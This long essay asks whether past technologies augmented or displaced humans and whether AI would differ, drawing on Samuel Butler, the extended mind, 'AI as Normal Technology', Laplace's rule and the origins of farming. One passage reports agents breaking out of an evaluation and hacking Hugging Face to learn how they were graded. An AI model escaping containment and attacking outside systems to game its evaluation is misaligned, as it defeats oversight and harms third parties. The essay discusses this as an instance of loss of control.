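# Whether past technologies augmented humans or displaced them, and whether evolving AI would differ

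## The question and its first statement by Samuel Butler

Augmentation and displacement are two old answers to the question of how tools have affected their makers. A technology augments people when it adds to what they can do and they still decide how to use it. It displaces people when it, or those who hold it, takes over a role or position they had. Any answer must fit a very long record. In *Technology over the long run* (2023), Max Roser of Our World in Data starts his timeline with stone tools about 3.4 million years ago and puts the control of fire at about 1 million years ago. He places farming, writing and the wheel within the last 12,000 years, and nearly everything else after 1800.

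Humans came out of this history as the species that decides what happens to the others. AI reopens the question of who decides because, as Roser notes, it can give immense power to those who control it and might also escape human control entirely. Ploughs and guns also gave their owners power. The worry that a technology could escape all its owners is more unusual, but Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, had it about steam engines in 1863.

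### Who lost what

"Did people lose their position to their tools?" is really three questions, because "people" can mean three things.

"Humans" can mean the species, which could lose its dominant position, meaning its ability to decide what happens to other species, to its tools and to itself. The word can also mean some human groups, such as a class or a nation that ends up under the rule of a better-equipped one, or individuals in particular roles, such as lamplighters replaced by automatic street lamps. Evidence about one of these cases is very weak evidence about the others, because a trade can vanish while the species gains, and a people can lose its land to invaders with better machines while humanity as a whole stays as firmly in charge as before. A claim of displacement is therefore incomplete without specifying who lost and what they lost.

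Arithmetic is a good example because "computer" was once a job title. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, compares the digital computer with the human computers of NASA, including Dorothy Vaughan, and classes the relationship as displacement. She is surely right about the individuals in that role, because a machine took over their work. For the species, the digital computer is among the clearest cases of augmentation in history, since humanity can do vastly more arithmetic than before and people still choose which calculations to run. For groups, the answer depends on who owned the computers and what they did with them.

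Guest uses narrower terms than this. She is concerned with mental work, and by displacement she means mainly that people lose a skill and that the machine hides the human labour behind it. But one of her examples shows how the same object can be judged differently depending on who uses it. An adult who can already add loses no skill by using a pocket calculator, while a child who is given one before learning to add may never learn, which is why schools keep calculators away from beginners.

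Depending on a technology is different from losing control of it. People depend on a technology when they can no longer live as they do without it, whoever controls it. A large city depends on lorries for its food, but its people still decide where the lorries go, how many to build and what might replace them. They have lost the option of giving up motor transport, and this is a real loss because anyone who can stop the lorries has power over the city. That power belongs to a person, not to the lorries, and the city would be just as dependent if that person were a friend. Dependence makes losing control more harmful, but it doesn't show that people have lost it.

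### 1863: machines as successors

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), later known as a novelist, sailed from England to New Zealand in 1859 to make money from sheep. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, two historians of the idea of self-reproducing machines, write in *Babbage Meets Darwin* that he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he landed and began writing about it for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863, *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

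Butler traces machinery from the lever, which he takes to be its common ancestor, to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, and argues that machines have developed far faster than animals and plants did. He has often heard people debate what sort of creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and he answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Every day, he writes, people give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and self-regulation will in time do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He predicts that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

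He did not find this prospect especially grim. People treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, he wrote, and a tame humanity would probably live better than the wild one. (He also claimed that meat-eating had added to the happiness of animals, which gives some idea of how straight his face was.)

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build the next ones. He asked readers to suppose that every animal in Great Britain except man died, and that all trade with other countries stopped. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he argued that machines would fare as badly or worse if mankind vanished. A ruler can therefore depend completely on those it rules. For example, people in Victorian Britain ruled their livestock but could not have lived as they did without it.

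This is a strong argument for distinguishing dependence from control, but Butler drops it a page later. He closes by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, that would prove their servitude has already begun. Yet by his own account the British could not have done without their cattle and sheep either, and that dependence did not put the animals in control.

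Butler makes another slip in the same passage. His evidence that machines were gaining ground is that more men every day spent their lives tending or improving them. This concerns individuals in particular roles, such as stokers, mechanics and engineers, whereas his conclusion, that machines will one day hold supremacy over the world, concerns the species. A stoker may lead a miserable life tending a ship's boiler, but the boiler still serves the shipowner who wants to get to Sydney.

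Machines need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and the need for reproduction matters most. Feeding and repairing machines gives people a reason to hope for decent treatment. Building them gives people influence over what machines become, because whoever builds the next generation chooses its design. Butler partly recognized this when he remarked that usefulness to man has played the part among machines that natural selection played among animals and plants. As long as that remains true, a machine spreads because somebody wants it.

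Butler gives two answers, within a few lines, to how long this would remain true. First he writes that the birth of new machines will stay "always in our hands". Then he says this will last only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and concedes that they may do so, since people would like nothing better and machinery already helped to make machinery. This is now called self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself without human help. Butler thought it very remote. If he had followed the thought through, he would have had to weaken his reassurance, because machines that reproduced by themselves might still need people as stokers and menders, but people would no longer choose which machines came next.

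### 1865: machines as limbs

Two years later, by then back in London, Butler sent the same newspaper a piece that took the other side. *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), whose title means something like "a tipsy late-night study", argues that the earlier correspondent was wrong to treat machines as creatures and to expect them to triumph over mankind. Butler doesn't admit that he was that correspondent. He now describes machines as "extra-corporaneous limbs", parts of the human body that are outside it.

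Butler illustrates this with a story about an ape that learned to carry a stick. Over millions of years, carrying it taught the ape's descendants to walk upright, and they could then use the stick to beat their younger brothers and, later, as a lever. Their minds developed as tools extended their bodies' reach. Bees have a high civilisation but no hands, so they never added tools to their bodies and have stayed almost the same. Butler describes a nineteenth-century Englishman as keeping part of his memory in a pocket-book and growing an umbrella when it rains, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He writes, "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", and adds the printing press to the list.

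Butler's 1863 and 1865 pieces differ in what they treat as evolving, not in any fact about machinery. In 1863 he described machines as a line of descent from the lever to the steamship, with people as their attendants. In the 1865 piece, humans are the ones evolving, and their tools are traits, like extra limbs. Ancestors added these limbs, natural selection preserved the useful ones, and society passed them on with modifications. Because a limb cannot replace its owner, this second view removes the fear of a takeover.

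Calling an engine a limb does not guarantee that it will obey. The description fits as long as a person's will sets the engine going, and Butler relies on this when he proposes to measure a rich man by the horse-power he can set in motion. An engine that started itself and built others like it would not fit this description well. The 1865 view therefore assumes that people will continue both to run machines and to make them, which the 1863 letter had put in doubt.

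The rivalry persists, but it moves from the species to human groups. If tools are part of the body, then people with more tools have bigger bodies. Butler declared with relish that the main varieties of the human race are the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms yet seen. A rich man in New Zealand can attach part of a steamship to himself and go to England when he likes, while a poor man can go no farther than the edge of his district. Butler said that he would not swear to all of this, and that he was ranking organisation, not worth. But the same reasoning led him to describe peoples with few implements as scarcely human. This ugly result is a fair warning that anyone who counts tools as part of the person will be tempted to count people with fewer tools as less.

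In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), Butler recalled that he believed more in the second answer, that machines are limbs, though he thought the letter proposing it was the worse piece of writing. He had reached the first answer by supposing that men were only very complicated machines, and then asking why machines should not become complicated enough to count as alive. He soon moved on to the view of machines as limbs. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) still gave more room to the first view, partly because he had lost his copy of the second letter and partly because there was "more amusement" in the first. His memory may not be reliable, since he placed the second letter days or weeks after the first, but it was printed more than two years later. Taylor and Dorin note that scholars have also disagreed about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or to mock it. These doubts matter little to the arguments,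 which can be judged without knowing what Butler believed.

### Selection outside biology

Butler's 1863 letter depends on the claim that machines can literally evolve. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) sets out three conditions for natural selection, which go back to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and the variants must be copied at different rates. Selection occurs in any population that meets all three conditions. DNA is one means of inheritance, and biologists worked with natural selection for decades before they knew what DNA did.

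Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution without biological reproduction. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator could show only simple static pages. Later ones varied in their features. Google Chrome, for example, had tabs, video, pop-up blocking and extensions. Each release kept most of the previous release's code, and users downloaded some browsers far more than others. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was protected from competition for a while because some websites required it and Microsoft stopped users from removing it, but it became slow and insecure, and more and more pages broke in it. Microsoft issued its last version in 2022 and moved to Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks argues that resemblance from one version to the next is enough for evolution, whether it comes from updating old code or copying a rival.

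The three conditions are easy to meet, and Butler's watches and steam engines meet them. A technology can do so and remain under human control, as browsers did for decades while programmers chose what to change in each one and users chose which to install. The American botanist Asa Gray had described the same arrangement in July 1860, three years before Butler's first letter. In a passage that Taylor and Dorin reprint, Gray imagines a man who fits new rigs and rudders to old boats and keeps the best for each use, eventually turning one primitive boat into skiffs and sloops. Gray also mentions what would happen "if boats could engender". In 1910 a newsletter of the Theosophists, a religious movement, objected to comparisons of this kind on the ground that technology evolves only when people consciously select it. That is true of boats and browsers, but not necessarily of all technology. The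 three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so a population whose members copied themselves could meet them without any person choosing.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a talk that Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a learning machine that made others like itself with slight accidental differences, so that those best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest. He drew on psychology, Herbert Spencer's writings about evolution and Charles Babbage's calculating engines, apparently without drawing on Butler, and his paper stayed unpublished until 1994. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal came closer to Butler's 1865 view when he predicted that people would rebuild their own bodies with machinery and would let artificial life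 evolve freely only as an experiment. He also thought that humanity might split into a mechanized branch and an unchanged one.

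## The view that tools extend people and leave them in charge

Butler's 1865 letter treated tools as limbs of the body. More than a century later, two philosophers made a more careful claim of the same kind about the mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, and denied that it stops at the skull. (A footnote lists the authors in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, so Andy Clark was the surer of the two.)

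### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers discuss the game Tetris, in which a player has to decide whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in one's head takes about a second, compared with about 300 milliseconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to describe the button any other way, since the only difference is that it is outside the head.

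Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and they argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook. A twin of Otto who had written "51st Street" would walk to 51st Street, even if his brain and body were identical to Otto's.

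The possibility that somebody could take Otto's notebook away doesn't set it apart from Inga's memory, which a surgeon could damage and a few drinks might impair for an evening. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one: he consults the notebook constantly, can get at its contents easily, trusts what he reads automatically, and wrote the entries because he had consciously accepted them. They treat the first three as crucial but are unsure whether past acceptance is necessary.

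If Clark and Chalmers are right, tools leave people in charge because there is nobody else to take over. Otto and his notebook make up one agent, so a better notebook makes a more capable Otto. They think language works the same way and may account for as much of humanity's recent intellectual explosion as any change inside the brain.

However, their paper is about where minds are located and makes no claim about who controls them. If a stranger changes "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook, Otto will trust the entry and walk to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers mention the tampered notebook as a puzzle and leave it open. They also accept that a person's beliefs might partly reside in a secretary or an accountant, and an accountant can embezzle from a client. So something can pass their test for being part of a person's mind and still work against that person. This hardly matters while Otto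 writes his own notebook, but it matters a great deal if a system composes the entries and Otto first reads them when he needs them. Unless people also decide what their tools contain and do, the extended mind doesn't support the view that tools leave people in charge.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. The technologies they call "normal" include major ones such as electricity and the internet.

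Narayanan and Kapoor begin by replacing intelligence with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They object to ranking species on a line of increasing intelligence with future AI far beyond humans, as writers who fear AI often do. They argue that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on one scale, and that intelligence is the wrong quantity to compare anyway. Modern people differ little from their distant ancestors in biology, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the system is more intelligent than those people.

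They admit that chess is an exception. A human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, because speed matters so much. But they think that few real tasks are like chess, and that where speed matters, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people control the whole. They also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The condition about self-interest excludes a lot of evidence. In some of the experiments they discuss, researchers asked people only whether they believed a claim, or asked them to give a small bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion from AI.

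Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability turns into power by itself, because people have to decide to use a system and then learn how. Electric dynamos brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in catching sepsis that the doctor hasn't yet noticed.

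This slowness gives people time to catch bad systems. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would be redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines. They think markets will mostly encourage this oversight. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo got ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media turned out worse, because harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow.

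"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis. This is a large omission because the rest of the argument depends on slow, careful adoption, and an army that fears defeat has a reason to deploy a system before testing it properly.

### How the authors revised the claim

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as a claim about causes in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They wrote that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They added that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In a footnote they conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a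 July keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explained why he was not especially worried about recursive self-improvement.

That same summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) blames OpenAI for inadequate precautions and says known methods would have prevented the attack. But it also calls the control of AI agents "not a solved problem" and says future control depends on adequate investment in research, usable tools and changes to how AI companies run themselves.

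This is an honest retreat from "not particularly hard", and it makes the thesis conditional. In 2025, the thesis was that control would follow mostly from the way people adopt technology. By late 2026, it was that people would keep control if companies and governments worked hard enough at it, and many who worry about AI would agree with that. The incident came nowhere near costing humanity its dominant position, but it showed that a system can be a technology, owned by a company and running on that company's computers, and still do things that nobody there wanted.

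### The argument in steps

Many people who have never read either work find its conclusion obvious. Their reasoning, when they spell it out, runs roughly like this:

1. Past technologies needed people to design, run and reproduce them.
2. Whoever a technology needs keeps control of it.
3. AI is a technology.
4. So people will keep control of AI.

Step 1 is close to true. Crops and farm animals are partial exceptions because they reproduce by themselves, but farmers still choose which ones breed.

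Butler's example of Victorian livestock shows that step 2 is false as it stands. Being needed gives power only to those who can withhold what they supply and know that they can. In *The Turing Trap*, an essay on AI and labour, Brynjolfsson (2022) gives a better version of this step, arguing that people who remain indispensable to production keep their bargaining power at work and in politics. The useful knowledge in an economy has mostly been in human brains, where no employer can collect it all or take it away from its owner. Once it moves into machines, somebody can buy, sell and concentrate it. Brynjolfsson is concerned with workers losing power to other people, the owners of machines, but the same mechanism explains humanity's control of its tools. People could always stop building steam engines, and no one else was going to build them. Step 2 therefore becomes plausible if it says that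 those who design, run and reproduce a technology, and can refuse to do so, keep control of it.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. AI is certainly a technology if the word just means something that people have made, but the conclusion follows only if AI will also keep needing people, as ploughs and engines did. Calling AI a technology doesn't establish that, because a machine that designed, ran and copied itself would still be something that people had originally made. The only evidence the argument offers that AI will keep needing people is that earlier technologies did.

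Narayanan and Kapoor openly rely on a similar assumption. They take AI to be similar enough to past technologies that well-established patterns, such as slow adoption, should hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a sensible starting point, but how much confidence it justifies depends on how well past cases predict the next one.

### Twenty technologies and Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for questions of this kind. Suppose that something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, and that at the outset its probability *p* could have been anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ, so values of *p* near 1 gain weight as the run gets longer. Averaging over all values with those weights gives the probability that it will happen next time:

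∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If 20 major technologies have not displaced humanity from its dominant position, the chance that the next one won't either is 21/22, or about 95%.

The result depends on how finely one divides history. Someone who counts only fire, farming, writing, printing and machinery gets a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the next technology will be harmless, while someone who counts a thousand inventions gets 99.9%. The odds also fall over a longer period. After 20 harmless technologies, the chance that all of the next 20 will be harmless is 21/41, or about 51%. And the tally shows no losses only because it counts losses to the species as a whole, leaving out human groups that lost land or work to better-equipped rivals.

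Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation. They hold that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to estimate a frequency, as insurers do with car accidents. This seems to conflict with their own starting assumption. If past technologies are too different from AI to show how risky it is, it is hard to see how they can be similar enough to reassure anyone. Their best answer is that the speed of adoption depends mostly on people and institutions, which AI has not replaced, so the record can be good evidence about speed even if it is poor evidence about control. That answer seems right, but it means that the history of dynamos and factories supports their claim that AI's effects will be gradual much better than their claim that people will stay in charge, since people can also lose control gradually.

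Laplace's rule treats AI as the same kind of case as the other 20. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt this. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved on to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move on to if machines replaced brains as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would specify tasks and supervise AI. Brynjolfsson takes an optimistic view of the past, noting that the median hourly wage has grown more than tenfold since 1820 and that jet engines led to more pilots. But he warns that this pattern may not continue, because the technologies now being developed differ from those that mattered before.

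### Gorillas and other hominins

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a different comparison, which he calls the gorilla problem. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans do with forests and guns, though very few humans wish them harm.

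Humanity's closer relatives fared worse. When *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, other hominins (members of the human branch of the apes) were already living elsewhere, including the Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, the Denisovans in Asia, and small-bodied species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. All of them disappeared within tens of thousands of years.

Suppose that gorillas and these four hominins make five encounters between a more and a less capable species, and that the less capable one lost every time. Laplace's rule then gives a 6/7 chance, about 86%, that the less capable species will lose the next encounter too. So the same rule puts the risk from AI at about 5% or at 86%, depending on whether AI belongs with tools or with rival species. Someone who is unsure can combine the two. A person who is 90% confident that AI belongs with tools should put the risk at

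0.9 × 1/22 + 0.1 × 6/7 ≈ 13%

and about two thirds of that comes from the possibility this person considers unlikely. At 50% confidence the risk is 45%. Adding more harmless tools to the list barely helps, because even with an endless supply of them, the person with 90% confidence can't get below 8.6%. None of these numbers is a serious estimate of anything, but they show that the choice of comparison matters far more than the length of the record.

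The evidence about hominins is also weaker than a count of five losses out of five makes it seem. Researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals vanished. Some think that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted them through better tools, wider social networks or larger numbers. Others point to abrupt changes in climate, or to the Neanderthals' small, scattered groups, which could have died out from inbreeding and bad luck without any rival. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA because the two groups interbred, so some of the apparent displacement was absorption. Neanderthals also had brains about as large as those of modern humans, and people believe they were less capable partly because they disappeared.

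These doubts change the risk less than one might expect. If only three of the five species lost out to a more capable rival, Laplace's rule gives 4/7, or 57%, and the risk for the person with 90% confidence falls from 13% to about 10%.

Other replies challenge the comparison itself. One draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power. Humans with essentially modern brains lived alongside gorillas for a very long time without threatening them as a species, until human technology changed. This is a good objection to ranking species by intelligence, but it leaves open whether AI systems might accumulate power as humans did. A stronger reply is that gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas people design and test AI systems and can usually turn them off.

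Ploughs never displaced humanity because they can't plough a field or make more ploughs without people. Humans could displace gorillas because they could feed themselves, multiply and make tools without gorillas' help. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the newcomer needed those who were already there. It is therefore more useful to ask how far AI systems need people to design, run and copy them, and whether people could refuse, than to argue about whether AI is more like a plough or a primate.

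### Only survivors keep the record

Another objection applies even if AI belongs with the 20 technologies. If a displaced species writes no histories, any species that lists its past technologies will find that none displaced it, however dangerous technology is. The list is then no evidence of safety, and Laplace's observer would return to the initial estimate of a 1/2 chance that the next technology leaves people in charge, instead of 21/22.

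In this strong form, the objection assumes that displacement leaves nobody to write about it. It therefore works for extinction but much less well for domestication. The tame humans in Butler's 1863 letter could presumably still have published a newspaper. They would have noticed that they had lost their position, and their list of past technologies would have included one that displaced them.

Survivors can also see near misses, so if technologies had often come close to displacing the whole species, history should contain cases in which a tool almost escaped human control. Nuclear weapons have caused terrifying moments, but the danger was that people would launch them. It is hard to find any case before computers in which a tool acting by itself came close to taking anything from humanity as a whole.

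The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all of its many expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, if each of the 20 technologies had had an even chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would have been about one in a million. Humanity's survival therefore supports the view that those technologies were fairly safe, although philosophers disagree about when people may count their own existence as evidence.

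Perhaps the simplest reply is that people don't need a list to know that ploughs are safe, because anyone can see that a plough can't move by itself, choose a field or make another plough. That knowledge comes from how ploughs work, so it doesn't depend on who survived to write it down. But it applies only to ploughs and things with the same limits, and people can find out whether AI has those limits only by examining AI.

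## The view that people come to serve what they make

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Three of its chapters, "The Book of the Machines", give the argument that persuaded them. Butler's imaginary author argues that steam engines may have a reproductive system even though they need engineers to make them, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen.

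In his 1863 letter, Butler treated machine reproduction as a remote possibility, but *Erewhon* presents it as already happening. No engine builds a copy of itself, but Taylor and Dorin explain that Butler was now thinking about the collective reproduction of many different machines. He compared a complicated machine to "a city or society" and pointed out that other machines had helped to make nearly every machine in use.

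Butler's author says people help machines because machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". His better argument is that animals improve because they compete, and since machines can't compete by themselves, their owners do it for them. A manufacturer who keeps his old looms will lose business to a rival with new ones. Both can choose which looms to buy, but they must buy good ones to stay in business, whatever they think of looms in general.

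This partly answers the obvious objection to the bee comparison, that engineers design engines but bees can't redesign clover. Designing machines gives people real power, but they could go on choosing between machines for centuries after losing the power to give up machines altogether.

### What technologies require

The political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, surveyed a century of writing about technology out of control and found many theories like Butler's, in which technology evolves and each human generation merely carries it to the next. He thought these theorists all made the same mistake of choosing categories that leave out free, conscious people and then treating the absence of any human role as a discovery. Butler's author is open to this criticism, because describing a foundry purely as engines producing engines leaves out the decisions its engineers are still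 making.

Winner kept a more concrete version of the idea, the "technological imperative", which holds that a technology works only if people rebuild its surroundings to suit it. People who want cars, for example, must also supply factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on how this happened in the industrial revolution. Textile machinery increased the demand for coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. To move all these goods, people built railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and coal. People made a decision at each step, but earlier decisions had largely determined it.

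He also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. The desire to move about becomes a desire to own a car. People who admire efficiency at work start to apply it everywhere, and take speed-reading courses that treat finishing a book as the goal of reading it. These examples are suggestive, but they don't prove much. Someone who wants a car may still just want to travel, and see a car as a way to do it. Better evidence would be a technology that kept spreading while it left its users worse off by their own standards.

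Winner's most useful point is about mutual dependence. A household depends on its electricity company, but losing that household would hardly affect the company. The company does depend on its customers as a group, and they could force it to meet their demands by all switching off at once, if they could organize this and were willing to go without electricity. So people who could collectively refuse a technology may have almost no power over it individually. This weakens the reassuring argument that a technology that needs people will stay under their control.

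### Blackmore's third replicator

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, bases a bolder claim on the idea of a replicator, which is information that gets copied. Genes were the first replicators, and memes followed when human ancestors began to imitate one another. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for whatever people copy by imitation, such as songs, skills and recipes. Blackmore thinks memes competed for the use of human brains and so favoured bigger ones, even though these needed more energy. She compares memes at that stage to parasites that later became symbiotic with their hosts.

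She argues that a third replicator is now emerging, which she called "temes", meaning digital information that machines copy, vary and select. She writes that people are "stepping stones from one replicator to the next", though they like to see themselves as the designers of this new world. They may end up doing little more than supplying the new replicator with energy, like mitochondria, which were once independent organisms and now power living cells.

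Her evidence in 2010 was thin. She cited programs that recombined old texts into new essays and poems, and search engines that selected web pages. She conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting and ran the power stations. When a reader described how much the internet had helped his research, she replied that he was still the one choosing, and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched for their own purposes. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* reports that by a later talk she had changed the name to "tremes" and decided that copying, variation and selection were now happening without people.

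Many researchers reject memes altogether. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, deny that cultural variants are replicators, and others object that each learner reconstructs an idea instead of copying it. A former meme enthusiast complained of "handwaving" in a magazine version of Blackmore's argument (*Dreams of memes and replicator machines*, Evolving Thoughts, 2009). But the objection about copying hardly applies to digital files, which computers copy almost perfectly, so the case for the third replicator may be stronger than the case for the second.

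The harder problem for Blackmore is that a good recipe spreads because people like the food. When the technologies that spread also benefit their users, her theory and the view that tools extend people predict the same history. The two views differ about technologies that spread without benefiting their users, and farming may be the largest example.

### How crops and farmers came to need each other

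In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari claims that wheat domesticated people, rather than the reverse. Salon (2022) quotes him as saying that wheat was "just a wild grass, one of many" ten thousand years ago and notes his point that it spread over the world within a few millennia. Salon itself concludes that people and plants domesticated each other.

That view has a long scientific history. *Symbiosis, Instability, and the Origins and Spread of Agriculture* (Rindos, Aschmann et al., 1980) treats domestication as a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners, which evolves between plants and the animals that feed on them. This definition is broader than breeding for traits that people want. It can include leaf-cutter ants, which cultivate their food, presumably without any concept of agriculture.

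The process in cereals began with people gathering wild grain. In wild barley, the stem at the base of each ripe grain is brittle, so the ear shatters and drops its seed, at most about two metres from the parent plant according to Seed World's *Anthropogenic Seed Dispersal*. A few plants have a mutation that toughens the stem and keeps the grain on the ear. This is a handicap in the wild but an advantage when people harvest, because they lose much of the grain from brittle ears and keep nearly all of it from tough ones. If people sow some of the harvest, tough plants make up a larger share of the next crop.

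Suppose that reapers bring home all the grain from tough ears and half of the grain from brittle ones. The ratio of tough plants to brittle plants then doubles with each sowing:

ratio after *n* harvests = 2ⁿ × starting ratio

If one plant in a million is tough at the start, about half are tough after 20 harvests, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Nobody has to want this change or notice it. Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?*, found that the real change took more than a thousand years, so selection must have been much weaker than in this example. People may have weakened it by cutting the ears before they were fully ripe, or by topping up their seed from wild stands.

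Barley with tough ears can't scatter its own seed, so it needs people to do it. In *Anthropogenic Seed Dispersal*, the archaeobotanist Robert Spengler argues that all the earliest traits of domesticated plants came from relationships in which humans spread the seed. Conscious breeding came much later. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) lists other common changes, including larger seeds, faster growth and weaker dormancy. Dormancy lets a wild seed wait in the soil for a better season, but a farmer wants the whole field to come up at once.

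Farmers changed too, mostly in how they lived. The political scientist James Scott writes in *Against the Grain* (2017) that foragers who often moved camp tended to space their children about four years apart, because a mother can't easily carry two infants. Settled women could have children sooner. Villages grew, fields replaced the wild plants and animals that people had lived on, and after some generations there were more people than foraging could feed.

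According to Danny Reviews' *The Origins of Agriculture*, a review of Rindos's later book, Rindos thought that farming also spread because it made the food supply less stable. In his account, this caused more people to emigrate, and they took their crops and their way of farming with them.

Crops are less dependent on people than they seem. Gering and colleagues cite 23 plants that escaped from cultivation and became weeds or invaders, and rice has done so several times in Asia and North America. Farmers have sometimes left farming too. Scott describes people leaving early states to forage or herd. But a few families could do this much more easily than a whole society, because there was not enough wild food for everyone.

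### Shorter farmers, more of them

Skeletons are the main evidence on whether early farmers lived worse than foragers. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 1984 collection edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, covered 21 societies that took up farming. *Stature and Robusticity during the Agricultural Transition* (Mummert et al., 2011) reports that health declined in 19 of them.

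Dickson Mounds in Illinois is the best-known case. Archaeologists there excavated about 800 skeletons from before and after people turned to intensive maize farming around 1150. Jared Diamond summarized the results in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). The farmers had nearly 50% more tooth enamel defects, which form when hunger or illness interrupts a child's growth, than the people before them. They also had four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection, and life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

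The last figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers estimate life expectancy from the ages of the dead, and a growing population has more children, so more of its dead are children even if nobody's chances have worsened. Suppose that half of all people die at 2 and the other half at 50. In a population of constant size, the average age at death is 26. If births increase by 1% a year, the people dying at 50 come from a much smaller generation than the infants, and the average falls to about 20. That is nearly the whole drop at Dickson Mounds, with no change in anybody's health. (Growth of 1% a year is fast for a prehistoric village, but possible for a while.)

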